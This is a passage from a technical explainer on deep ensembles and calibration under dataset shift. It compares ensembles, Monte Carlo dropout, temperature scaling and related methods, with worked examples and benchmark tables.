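The networks never interact, so they can train at the same time on different machines. An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network, and $M$ times as much storage.

The original recipe had an optional extra, adversarial training. For each training input $x$, the method computes the direction in which a small change would most increase the loss, and adds the changed input to the training data with the same label:

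$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is about 1% of the input's range. Adversarial training is meant to make predictions change smoothly around each training example. It improved results on handwritten digits for every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. On the regression datasets, it made no significant difference. Later users mostly dropped it. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles without it, and McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, left it out when they trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño.

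### Why every network trains on all the data

Older ensembles, such as random forests, often give each member a different sample of the training data. This technique, called bagging, draws $N$ examples with replacement from a set of $N$. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

so each member misses about 37% of the data. The loss can be worthwhile for a learning method that would otherwise produce the same model every time, because averaging identical models achieves nothing. Neural networks already differ without bagging, since different random starts lead training to different solutions, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, later showed. They also tend to need a lot of data.

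Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) had already found that it lowered the accuracy of image classifiers, and *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports no improvement from adding it. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) points out that a bagged ensemble may even do worse than one network trained on all the data. Some statisticians still recommend bagging. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that bagging increases the disagreement among members, and that nobody knows in advance how much disagreement is right.

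### Predicting a number

In regression, the network predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, instead of a class. An ordinary regression network outputs a single value and trains on squared error, which provides no estimate of uncertainty. Each member of a deep ensemble instead outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together define a normal distribution. The training loss is the NLL of that distribution, apart from a constant:

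$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

Increasing the variance makes the second term smaller and the first term larger. If the typical squared error for an input is 9, the loss is lowest when the variance is 9.

The average of several normal distributions is generally not normal, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

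$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

The second formula equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If one network predicts 10 °C with a variance of 4 and another predicts 14 °C with a variance of 6, the ensemble's mean is 12 °C and its variance is 9. Of that variance, 5 comes from the noise the networks predict and 4 from their disagreement.

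A simpler method trains the networks on squared error and uses only the spread of their predictions as the variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on a dataset where the task is to predict a song's release year. The method's 80% intervals contained only about 20% of the true years, while the intervals from networks with a learned variance were close to calibrated.

### What averaging guarantees

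Suppose two networks classify the same input, and one gives a class a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. The ensemble averages these to 0.7. If that class is correct, the log losses are as follows.

| | Probability of the correct class | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Second network | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Average of the two losses | | 0.399 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.357 |

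The ensemble's loss is lower than the average loss of its members. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any convex function, meaning one whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The graph of $-\log p$ sags below the line between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, so its height at the midpoint, 0.7, is less than the average of its heights at the two ends. In general,

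$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(-\log p_m\right)$$

The inequality holds for every input, whichever class is correct. If the other class had been correct in the example, the ensemble's loss would have been 1.204 and the members' average loss 1.498.

The Brier score is also convex, and McAfee and Barnes point out that the gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the example, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, and the ensemble's score is 0.18. Each member's probabilities differ from the average by 0.2 on both classes, so the summed variance is $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$, which is the difference between 0.26 and 0.18.

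*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) extends the argument to ensembles of different sizes. The average of three members equals the average of the three possible two-member ensembles, so by Jensen's inequality the three-member ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of the pairs. The same step works for any size, so adding a member never raises the expected loss as long as no member is expected to be better than another.

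Jensen's inequality guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members, but the best member can still have a lower loss than the ensemble. In the example, the first network alone would have had a loss of 0.105. However, nobody knows beforehand which network will be best on a given input, and over a whole test set the ensemble often beats every member, as it did for McAfee and Barnes. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that an ensemble is calibrated or that it beats some other model, such as one larger network.

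The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy, because classification error is not convex. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct class in a two-class problem. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Its log loss is still lower than the members' average, 0.84 against 1.11. When Mattei and Garreau averaged networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless skin growths, log loss fell steadily as they added members, but accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others.

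### Splitting the ensemble's uncertainty

The members' separate predictions give some indication of whether an ensemble's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Heiss and colleagues compare aleatoric uncertainty to a group of doctors who all say they cannot make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to a group who give confident but contradictory diagnoses.

The usual way to separate them starts from entropy, which is zero when a distribution puts all its probability on one class and largest when all classes are equally likely:

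$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions measures the uncertainty that each network reports by itself, and researchers treat it as aleatoric. The remainder comes from disagreement and counts as epistemic:

$$\underbrace{H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_m \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

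The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from the ensemble. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the members agree. It is also the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network.

For the two networks above, the ensemble's distribution (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' entropies are 0.325 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.693 for (0.5, 0.5), and their average is 0.509. The difference of 0.102 nats, about a sixth of the total, is the epistemic uncertainty.

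The equation is exact, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One objection is that the epistemic term isn't highest under complete ignorance, which statisticians often represent by spreading belief evenly over every probability from 0 to 1. A very large ensemble whose members' predictions were spread this way would have a total entropy of 0.693 nats, of which only 0.193 would count as epistemic. If half the members gave a probability of 0 and the other half gave 1, all 0.693 would count as epistemic, even though this ensemble has ruled out every probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues also argue that the aleatoric term can't be trusted when the epistemic term is large, because it is then an average over unreliable predictions. An ensemble of five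 or ten networks is also a small sample of those that could fit the data, so it may miss some of the possible disagreement.

The entropy split is still the most widely used, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which uses a split based on variance instead. For one class, the total uncertainty is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the ensemble's probability. The aleatoric part is the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$, and the epistemic part is the variance of the $p_m$. In the example, the total is 0.21, the aleatoric part is 0.17 and the epistemic part is 0.04. Summed over the two classes, the epistemic part is 0.08, which equals the improvement in the Brier score from averaging.

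### The main rival: Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles mainly with Monte Carlo dropout because it was popular and almost as simple as an ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Users normally switch it off after training.

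Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time. Their method runs the same input through the network $T$ times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and averages the results. Disagreement among the runs indicates uncertainty. They proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, in which the posterior covers versions of the network with different units missing. The method trains only one network, and about ten runs give a reasonable estimate of the mean.

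Lakshminarayanan and colleagues questioned the Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout because a posterior should depend on the training data, but users often fix the dropout rate in advance. They found it more plausible to view the method as an ensemble whose members share weights, which led them to try an ensemble of separate networks. Gillis and Trappenberg list two practical weaknesses of the method. The networks that dropout produces are highly correlated, and the dropout rate controls both how strongly training is regularized and how uncertain the predictions look.

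### Ten regression datasets

The first comparison used ten standard regression datasets of 308 to 515,345 examples, on subjects such as house prices, the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings. Each ensemble had five networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. For most datasets, the researchers averaged the results over 20 random splits into training and test data. They compared the ensembles with methods that included Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate Bayesian method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight.

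The table gives the NLL on seven of the datasets. NLL can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed 1. The column for one network gives results for a single ensemble member with a learned variance.

| Dataset | Probabilistic backpropagation | Monte Carlo dropout | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
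| Energy | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.73 | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The ensemble had a lower NLL than probabilistic backpropagation on all ten datasets. It also had a lower NLL than Monte Carlo dropout on eight and was nearly level with it on the other two. A single network, without averaging, accounted for more than half of the improvement over dropout on Energy and all of it on Naval propulsion. This is probably because each network learned a separate variance for every input, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks used one noise level for the whole dataset. On Boston housing and Power plant, a single network was worse than dropout, but the ensemble was slightly better than dropout.

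The ensemble did less well on root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures how far the predicted means are from the true values. It was worse than dropout on eight of the ten datasets in the paper's table, though Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described it as slightly worse "on some datasets". On Energy, its RMSE was 2.09, against 1.66 for dropout. They attributed this to training on NLL, which gives errors less weight wherever the network predicts a large variance. Their appendix mostly supports the explanation. Five networks trained on squared error reached an RMSE of 1.61 on Energy, and they also did better than the NLL-trained ensemble on Boston housing, Concrete and Protein. They did worse on Yacht, a dataset on the resistance of boat hulls, with an RMSE of 2.78 against 1.58. Squared-error training also made the uncertainty estimates much worse, raising the NLL on Energy from 1.38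 to 9.54.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues copied the rival methods' results on these datasets from the papers that introduced them, rather than running the methods themselves. In October 2016, Gal and Ghahramani announced that their published error bars for dropout had been 4.5 times too wide. The ensemble paper's table still has the old error bars, which make some differences look less certain than they were. On Energy, for example, the RMSE ranges for dropout and the ensemble overlap with dropout's old error bar of 0.19 but not with the corrected one of 0.04. The copied figures also understated how well dropout could perform. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) trained dropout for longer and tuned it better, reaching an NLL of 1.21 on Energy.

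### Image classification

For classification, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained the dropout networks themselves, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Ensembles had better accuracy, NLL and Brier scores than Monte Carlo dropout on both datasets. The researchers compared equal numbers of ensemble networks and dropout runs, so the ensembles also had several times as much training.

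The researchers used ImageNet to test deep ensembles at scale. They lacked the computing power to run other methods on it, so they measured only the effect of adding networks to the ensemble. The last column is a calculation explained below the table.

| Networks | Error rate | NLL | Brier score | Brier score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 | (fitted) |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
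| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 | (fitted) |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The second network alone brought more than half of the improvement in NLL that ten networks achieved. The Brier score shows why the gains shrink. If the members are independent draws from the same training procedure, the variance of their average is the variance of one member divided by $M$, so the expected score is

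$$\text{Brier}_M = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{V}{M}$$

where $V$ is the variance of one member's probabilities, summed over the classes and averaged over the test images. The scores for one and five networks imply that $V$ is about 0.046 and that an infinite ensemble would score about 0.271. With these two numbers the formula reproduces the other scores in the table. Five networks therefore deliver 80% of the possible gain and ten deliver 90%, which makes the default of five a reasonable compromise.

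Fitting a temperature to a single network might have achieved some of the improvement in NLL with less computation, but the ImageNet experiment did not test this. The ensemble also lowered the error rate, which temperature scaling cannot do.

### Inputs from unseen classes

In the last experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether the ensemble would become less confident about inputs that belong to none of its classes. No prediction can be right for such an input, so ideally the probabilities would be close to uniform. The researchers trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters in the same format. They also trained networks on SVHN house numbers and tested them on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

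Both methods gave low-entropy predictions on the familiar classes, as they should. On the unseen classes, entropy rose much faster as networks were added to the ensemble than as runs were added to Monte Carlo dropout. For some letters, dropout still gave predictions with almost zero entropy, meaning that it assigned nearly all the probability to one digit. In a third test, the researchers trained an ensemble on only the dogs in ImageNet, and adding networks made its predictions on images of other things less certain. They did not compare the ensemble with another method in that test.

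The researchers tested the models on a mix of digits and letters, measuring accuracy only on predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because it confidently classified many letters as digits, whereas the ensemble's confident predictions were much more reliable.

An ensemble cannot use disagreement to detect an unfamiliar input when its members agree on it. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

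## How do the two methods fare when the data shift?

Accuracy usually falls when the data shift, and a model with trustworthy uncertainty estimates would become less confident to match. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a way that later studies followed. It found that deep ensembles held up best on most tasks and that temperature scaling fell behind as the shift grew. Lakshminarayanan, one of the inventors of deep ensembles, co-wrote the paper, but other groups have since reported similar results.

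### The 2019 benchmark

The study compared seven methods:

- an ordinary network with no correction
- the same kind of network with temperature scaling, fitted on unshifted validation data
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- Monte Carlo dropout
- variational inference, which approximates the posterior of a Bayesian neural network with a simpler distribution over the weights
- two cheaper methods that apply dropout or variational inference to the last layer only

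The researchers tuned every method's settings on unshifted validation data, except on ImageNet. They then tested the methods on images, text and advertising records.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. This gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set, in which every image kept its original label. The table summarizes the results across all 80, including the lower and upper quartiles of ECE.

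| Dataset | Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
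| ImageNet | No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Ensembles had the best Brier scores on both datasets, partly because they were also the most accurate. They were better calibrated mainly where the other methods did badly. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's ECE was about 40% lower on CIFAR-10 and about 60% lower on ImageNet. Shift still affected the ensemble's calibration, and its ECE on CIFAR-10 was more than three times as high at the upper quartile as at the lower one.

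Temperature scaling still did better than no correction on these images. It roughly halved the median ECE on CIFAR-10 but barely changed the Brier score on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. That holds for ECE in the table, but on ImageNet dropout had a worse Brier score than even the uncorrected network.

Another experiment doubled the width of the single networks to check whether the ensemble's advantage came from its size alone. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but most of the gain came from the first five.

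### Text and bacterial DNA

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. They then tested the networks on posts about the other ten topics and on sentences from an unrelated source. Only the ensembles consistently gave higher-entropy predictions on the unfamiliar topics. Temperature scaling did little to increase uncertainty on them.

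A similar test used DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria for training and added sequences from 60 other classes at test time. Ensembles again did best, but on this mixture, fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

In one test of this kind, networks trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 classified images of house numbers, and the temperature-scaled network's predictions had the highest entropy. This is weak evidence that it detected that the images were unfamiliar, because a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction.

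### Advertising data

The Criteo dataset contains 37 million records of online advertisements, and the task is to predict which advertisements users will click. Each record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categorical values with random ones, as if new categories had replaced old ones.

| Method | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile | ECE, median | NLL, median |
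|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.097 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.113 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.085 | 0.577 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.552 |

Temperature scaling did worse than no correction on all four measures. Ensembles had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout did better once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. Dropout had the best ECE, and the ensembles' ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's.

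None of these models was very useful under strong shift, so the differences between them matter less than they seem. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a model that ignored every feature and always predicted a 25% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.38. The uncorrected network's median score was slightly worse than that, and every method's upper-quartile score was worse too.

### Variational inference on handwritten digits

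A different method did best on MNIST. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the original digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It was less confident overall and made fewer confident mistakes. Temperature scaling did worse under shift than every method except the uncorrected network.

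This success did not carry over to harder problems. Variational inference was competitive on CIFAR-10, but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet or with their text model. On Criteo its Brier score was 0.512, far worse than a constant prediction would score. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect their ranking on other datasets.

### Why a temperature may not transfer

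Temperature scaling fits one number to the relationship between confidence and accuracy in the held-out data. If a shift changes that relationship, the best temperature changes too. The hypothetical two-class network from earlier had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 80% on held-out data, and its best temperature was 2.12. If its confidence falls to 0.90 on shifted data but its accuracy falls to 60%, the logit gap is $\log(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.20$. A confidence of 0.60 needs a gap of $\log(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.41$, so the best temperature is now 5.42.

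| Data | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence at $T = 2.12$ | Confidence at $T = 5.42$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Shifted | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The temperature fitted on held-out data removes about half of the network's overconfidence on shifted data. A higher temperature removes the rest but makes the network badly underconfident on unshifted data, so no single temperature works for both.

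A shift can also lower the best temperature. In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, the best temperature was $\sigma^2/2m$, where the two classes have mean scores of $m$ and $-m$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$. If blur halves $m$ and leaves the variance alone, the classes overlap more and the best temperature doubles. If poor lighting halves every score, $m$ halves but $\sigma^2$ falls to a quarter, so the best temperature halves. We can't tell from the held-out data which change to expect.

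This explains why temperature scaling can help on one shifted dataset and hurt on another. The NLL is convex in $1/T$, so moving the temperature part of the way towards its best value always lowers the NLL. An overconfident network gets a temperature above 1. If the shift makes the network even more overconfident, that temperature is too low but still better than no scaling, which fits the results on corrupted photographs. A network that is underconfident on held-out data gets a temperature below 1, which makes its predictions more extreme. If the shift then makes the network overconfident, this temperature raises the NLL.

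The second case almost certainly occurred on Criteo. At an infinite temperature, every record would get a probability of 0.5 and the NLL would be $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, which is lower than the uncorrected network's 0.788. By convexity, any temperature above 1 would have lowered the NLL. Temperature scaling raised it to 0.829, so the fitted temperature must have been below 1.

Networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users in a social network, may be at risk for the same reason. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that they are often underconfident on in-distribution data and that the calibration methods designed for them, like temperature scaling, fail under shift. Results can also differ between models on the same data. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that a temperature tuned on ordinary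 ImageNet photographs made a single ResNet worse on corrupted ones, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had found a small improvement.

A deep ensemble can adjust its confidence separately for each input. Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clear photograph. On a blurred version, one still gives "cat" 0.9 but the other gives "dog" 0.9. The ensemble's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 without refitting. Members with different designs may be more likely to disagree in this way. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) reports that automatically chosen sets of networks with varied architectures were more robust to shift than ordinary deep ensembles.

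### Unfamiliar examples of familiar classes

Blur and noise usually lower a network's confidence at least somewhat. Other shifts leave fewer signs that the input is unusual. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, 2026) trained networks on broad categories but left some subtypes of each category out of training. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from airplanes and cars and then have to classify ships. The photographs are clear, and the correct answer is still one of the network's classes.

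Su and colleagues' largest dataset has 25 categories from ImageNet, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 that appear only in the test data. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on unfamiliar ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. They also corrupted the familiar images until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the unfamiliar subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, the corruption lowered confidence by 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar subtypes.

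Temperature scaling and vector scaling were then fitted on held-out images of the familiar subtypes. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE in percentage points. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 also come from ImageNet, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants, animals and fungi.

| Dataset | Familiar, before | Familiar, temperature scaling | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, temperature scaling | Unfamiliar, vector scaling |
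|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 2.5 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Temperature scaling lowered the error on unfamiliar subtypes in all four datasets, but by less than half in three of them. Vector scaling, which is more flexible, did worse than temperature scaling on three datasets. Su and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted the familiar subtypes.

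The researchers also fitted a temperature directly on the unfamiliar images, using labels that nobody would have in practice. The best temperatures rose from 1.2–1.7 to about 2–3, and the ECE on unfamiliar subtypes fell to 2–5 points. The same temperatures raised the ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10 points, so the conflict in the two-class example also occurs in real networks.

To use both temperatures, a system would have to identify the unfamiliar images. Su and colleagues tried three standard ways of detecting them, and none worked well. Flagging images with low confidence caught at most 16% of the unfamiliar ones when the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar ones.

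Even the ideal temperature would do little or nothing to change how well confidence separates correct predictions from mistakes. On the 25-category dataset, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake 93% of the time for familiar subtypes but only 78% of the time for unfamiliar ones.

The damage varied greatly between categories. The training data had 117 subtypes of dog, and accuracy on unfamiliar dogs was still 96%. It had only three kinds of big cat, and accuracy fell from 96% on familiar kinds to 5% on unfamiliar ones, with an ECE of 81 points. Increasing the number of subtypes per category from one to four, with the number of training images fixed, shrank the gap in ECE between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes from 31 points to 23. More varied training data therefore helped where recalibration could not. The study did not test deep ensembles,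 so it does not show whether separately trained networks would disagree about the unfamiliar subtypes or make the same confident mistakes.

### Eight tasks with real shifts

Most tests of calibration under shift use artificial corruptions, which may not resemble the changes that models encounter in use. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses eight tasks with more realistic shifts. Four are medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different sources, and tissue slides from hospitals with different staining procedures. The others include animals photographed by cameras in new places, and drawings and paintings of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs. Two tasks, one of them Living-17, test the networks on subtypes they had not seen in training.

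The researchers trained 420 networks. Of these, 240 started from random weights and covered six designs, and 180 started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. For every task and starting point, they used five training losses: the ordinary loss, label smoothing, focal loss, entropy regularization (which rewards more spread-out predictions), and label smoothing combined with entropy regularization. They compared ten post-hoc methods, including temperature scaling and two methods designed for shifted data.

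One of these, energy-based scaling, gives each input its own temperature. It calculates a number called the energy from the logits,

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

and compares it with the energies of correct predictions and with those of mistakes and irrelevant images. An input whose energy is typical of the second group gets a higher temperature. Fitting the method therefore requires some images that have nothing to do with the task. Kim and Kwon, who introduced it in 2024, had reported the best results to date on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

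Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that the comparison had been unfair because the other methods had not used any irrelevant images, so they gave those methods, including temperature scaling, the same images. The images came from a collection of textures, and about one was added for every ten held-out images. Since a texture belongs to none of the classes, its target was an equal probability for every class.

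When ordinary temperature scaling also used the textures, it did at least as well under shift as energy-based scaling. Methods that used the textures differed significantly from those that did not, but there were no significant differences between methods after accounting for the textures. The earlier advantage of energy-based scaling therefore seems to have come from its extra data.

It may seem strange that pictures of textures improve a temperature for mammograms. The hypothetical two-class network suggests a reason. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out images, on which the network has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 80%. Adding 100 textures, also with a confidence of 0.95 but with a target of 0.5, lowers the overall target to

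$$\frac{1000 \times 0.80 + 100 \times 0.50}{1100} \approx 0.77$$

The best temperature rises from 2.12 to 2.41. On the shifted data from the same example, confidence falls from 0.74 to 0.71, which is closer to the accuracy of 0.60. On the ordinary data, it falls from 0.80 to 0.77, which is too low. With temperature scaling, the textures therefore lower confidence in general, even if they don't resemble the shifted data. This would worsen calibration if a shift left the network underconfident.

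The real results showed the same trade-off. On several of the eight tasks, methods that used textures were much better calibrated under shift but sometimes substantially worse on in-distribution data. A user who expects little shift may therefore prefer ordinary temperature scaling.

The other method designed for shift, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature for each input according to how far it lies from its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representations. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

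The choice of training loss mattered mainly when networks had no post-hoc calibration. Among such networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two subtype tasks, its ECE was half that of the ordinary loss. After post-hoc calibration, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average, whichever calibration method the researchers used, though the results depended on whether the researchers calibrated before or after averaging the networks' outputs.

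### Foundation models

Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever post-hoc method Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Size does not explain the difference, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and a network that started from a foundation model did better than one of the same design that started from random weights. Su and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit from starting with a network already trained on ImageNet, which reduced the gap in ECE between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes from 19 points to 13.

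But pretraining does not guarantee good calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to satellite and aerial images. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the models remained overconfident.

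Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, made almost no difference. At the middle cloud level, it changed ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose encoders. The average ECE on clean images was already below 0.04, so the temperature had little miscalibration to correct there.

Ensembles helped only partly, and for one encoder they increased the ECE at the highest cloud level. But Lehmann and colleagues combined five linear classifiers on top of the same fixed encoder, which is a weak version of a deep ensemble. All five classifiers receive the same representation of a cloudy image, and the loss of a linear classifier has no separate minima for different random initializations to reach. The result is a reason for caution about ensembles that share an encoder, more than about ensembles of fully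 trained networks.

Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that produces a distribution over functions, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### Using data from the new source

When unlabelled examples from the new source are available, a method can use them to choose a better temperature. The classic approach, importance weighting, gives each held-out example $x$ the weight

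$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and fits the temperature to the weighted examples. Suppose 90% of the held-out photographs are clear and 10% are hazy, but half of the new ones are hazy. Each clear photograph then gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each hazy one a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this approach works only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same and every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old data. Unfamiliar subtypes violate the second condition. If the held-out data contain no ships, for example, no weighting of the cars and airplanes can show how accurate the network will be on ships.

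The weights are also hard to estimate. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability $g$ of being old, the weight is $(1-g)/g$. A probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 9, but 0.01 gives 99, so an overconfident classifier can let a few examples dominate the fit. The method therefore applies temperature scaling to the second classifier as well.

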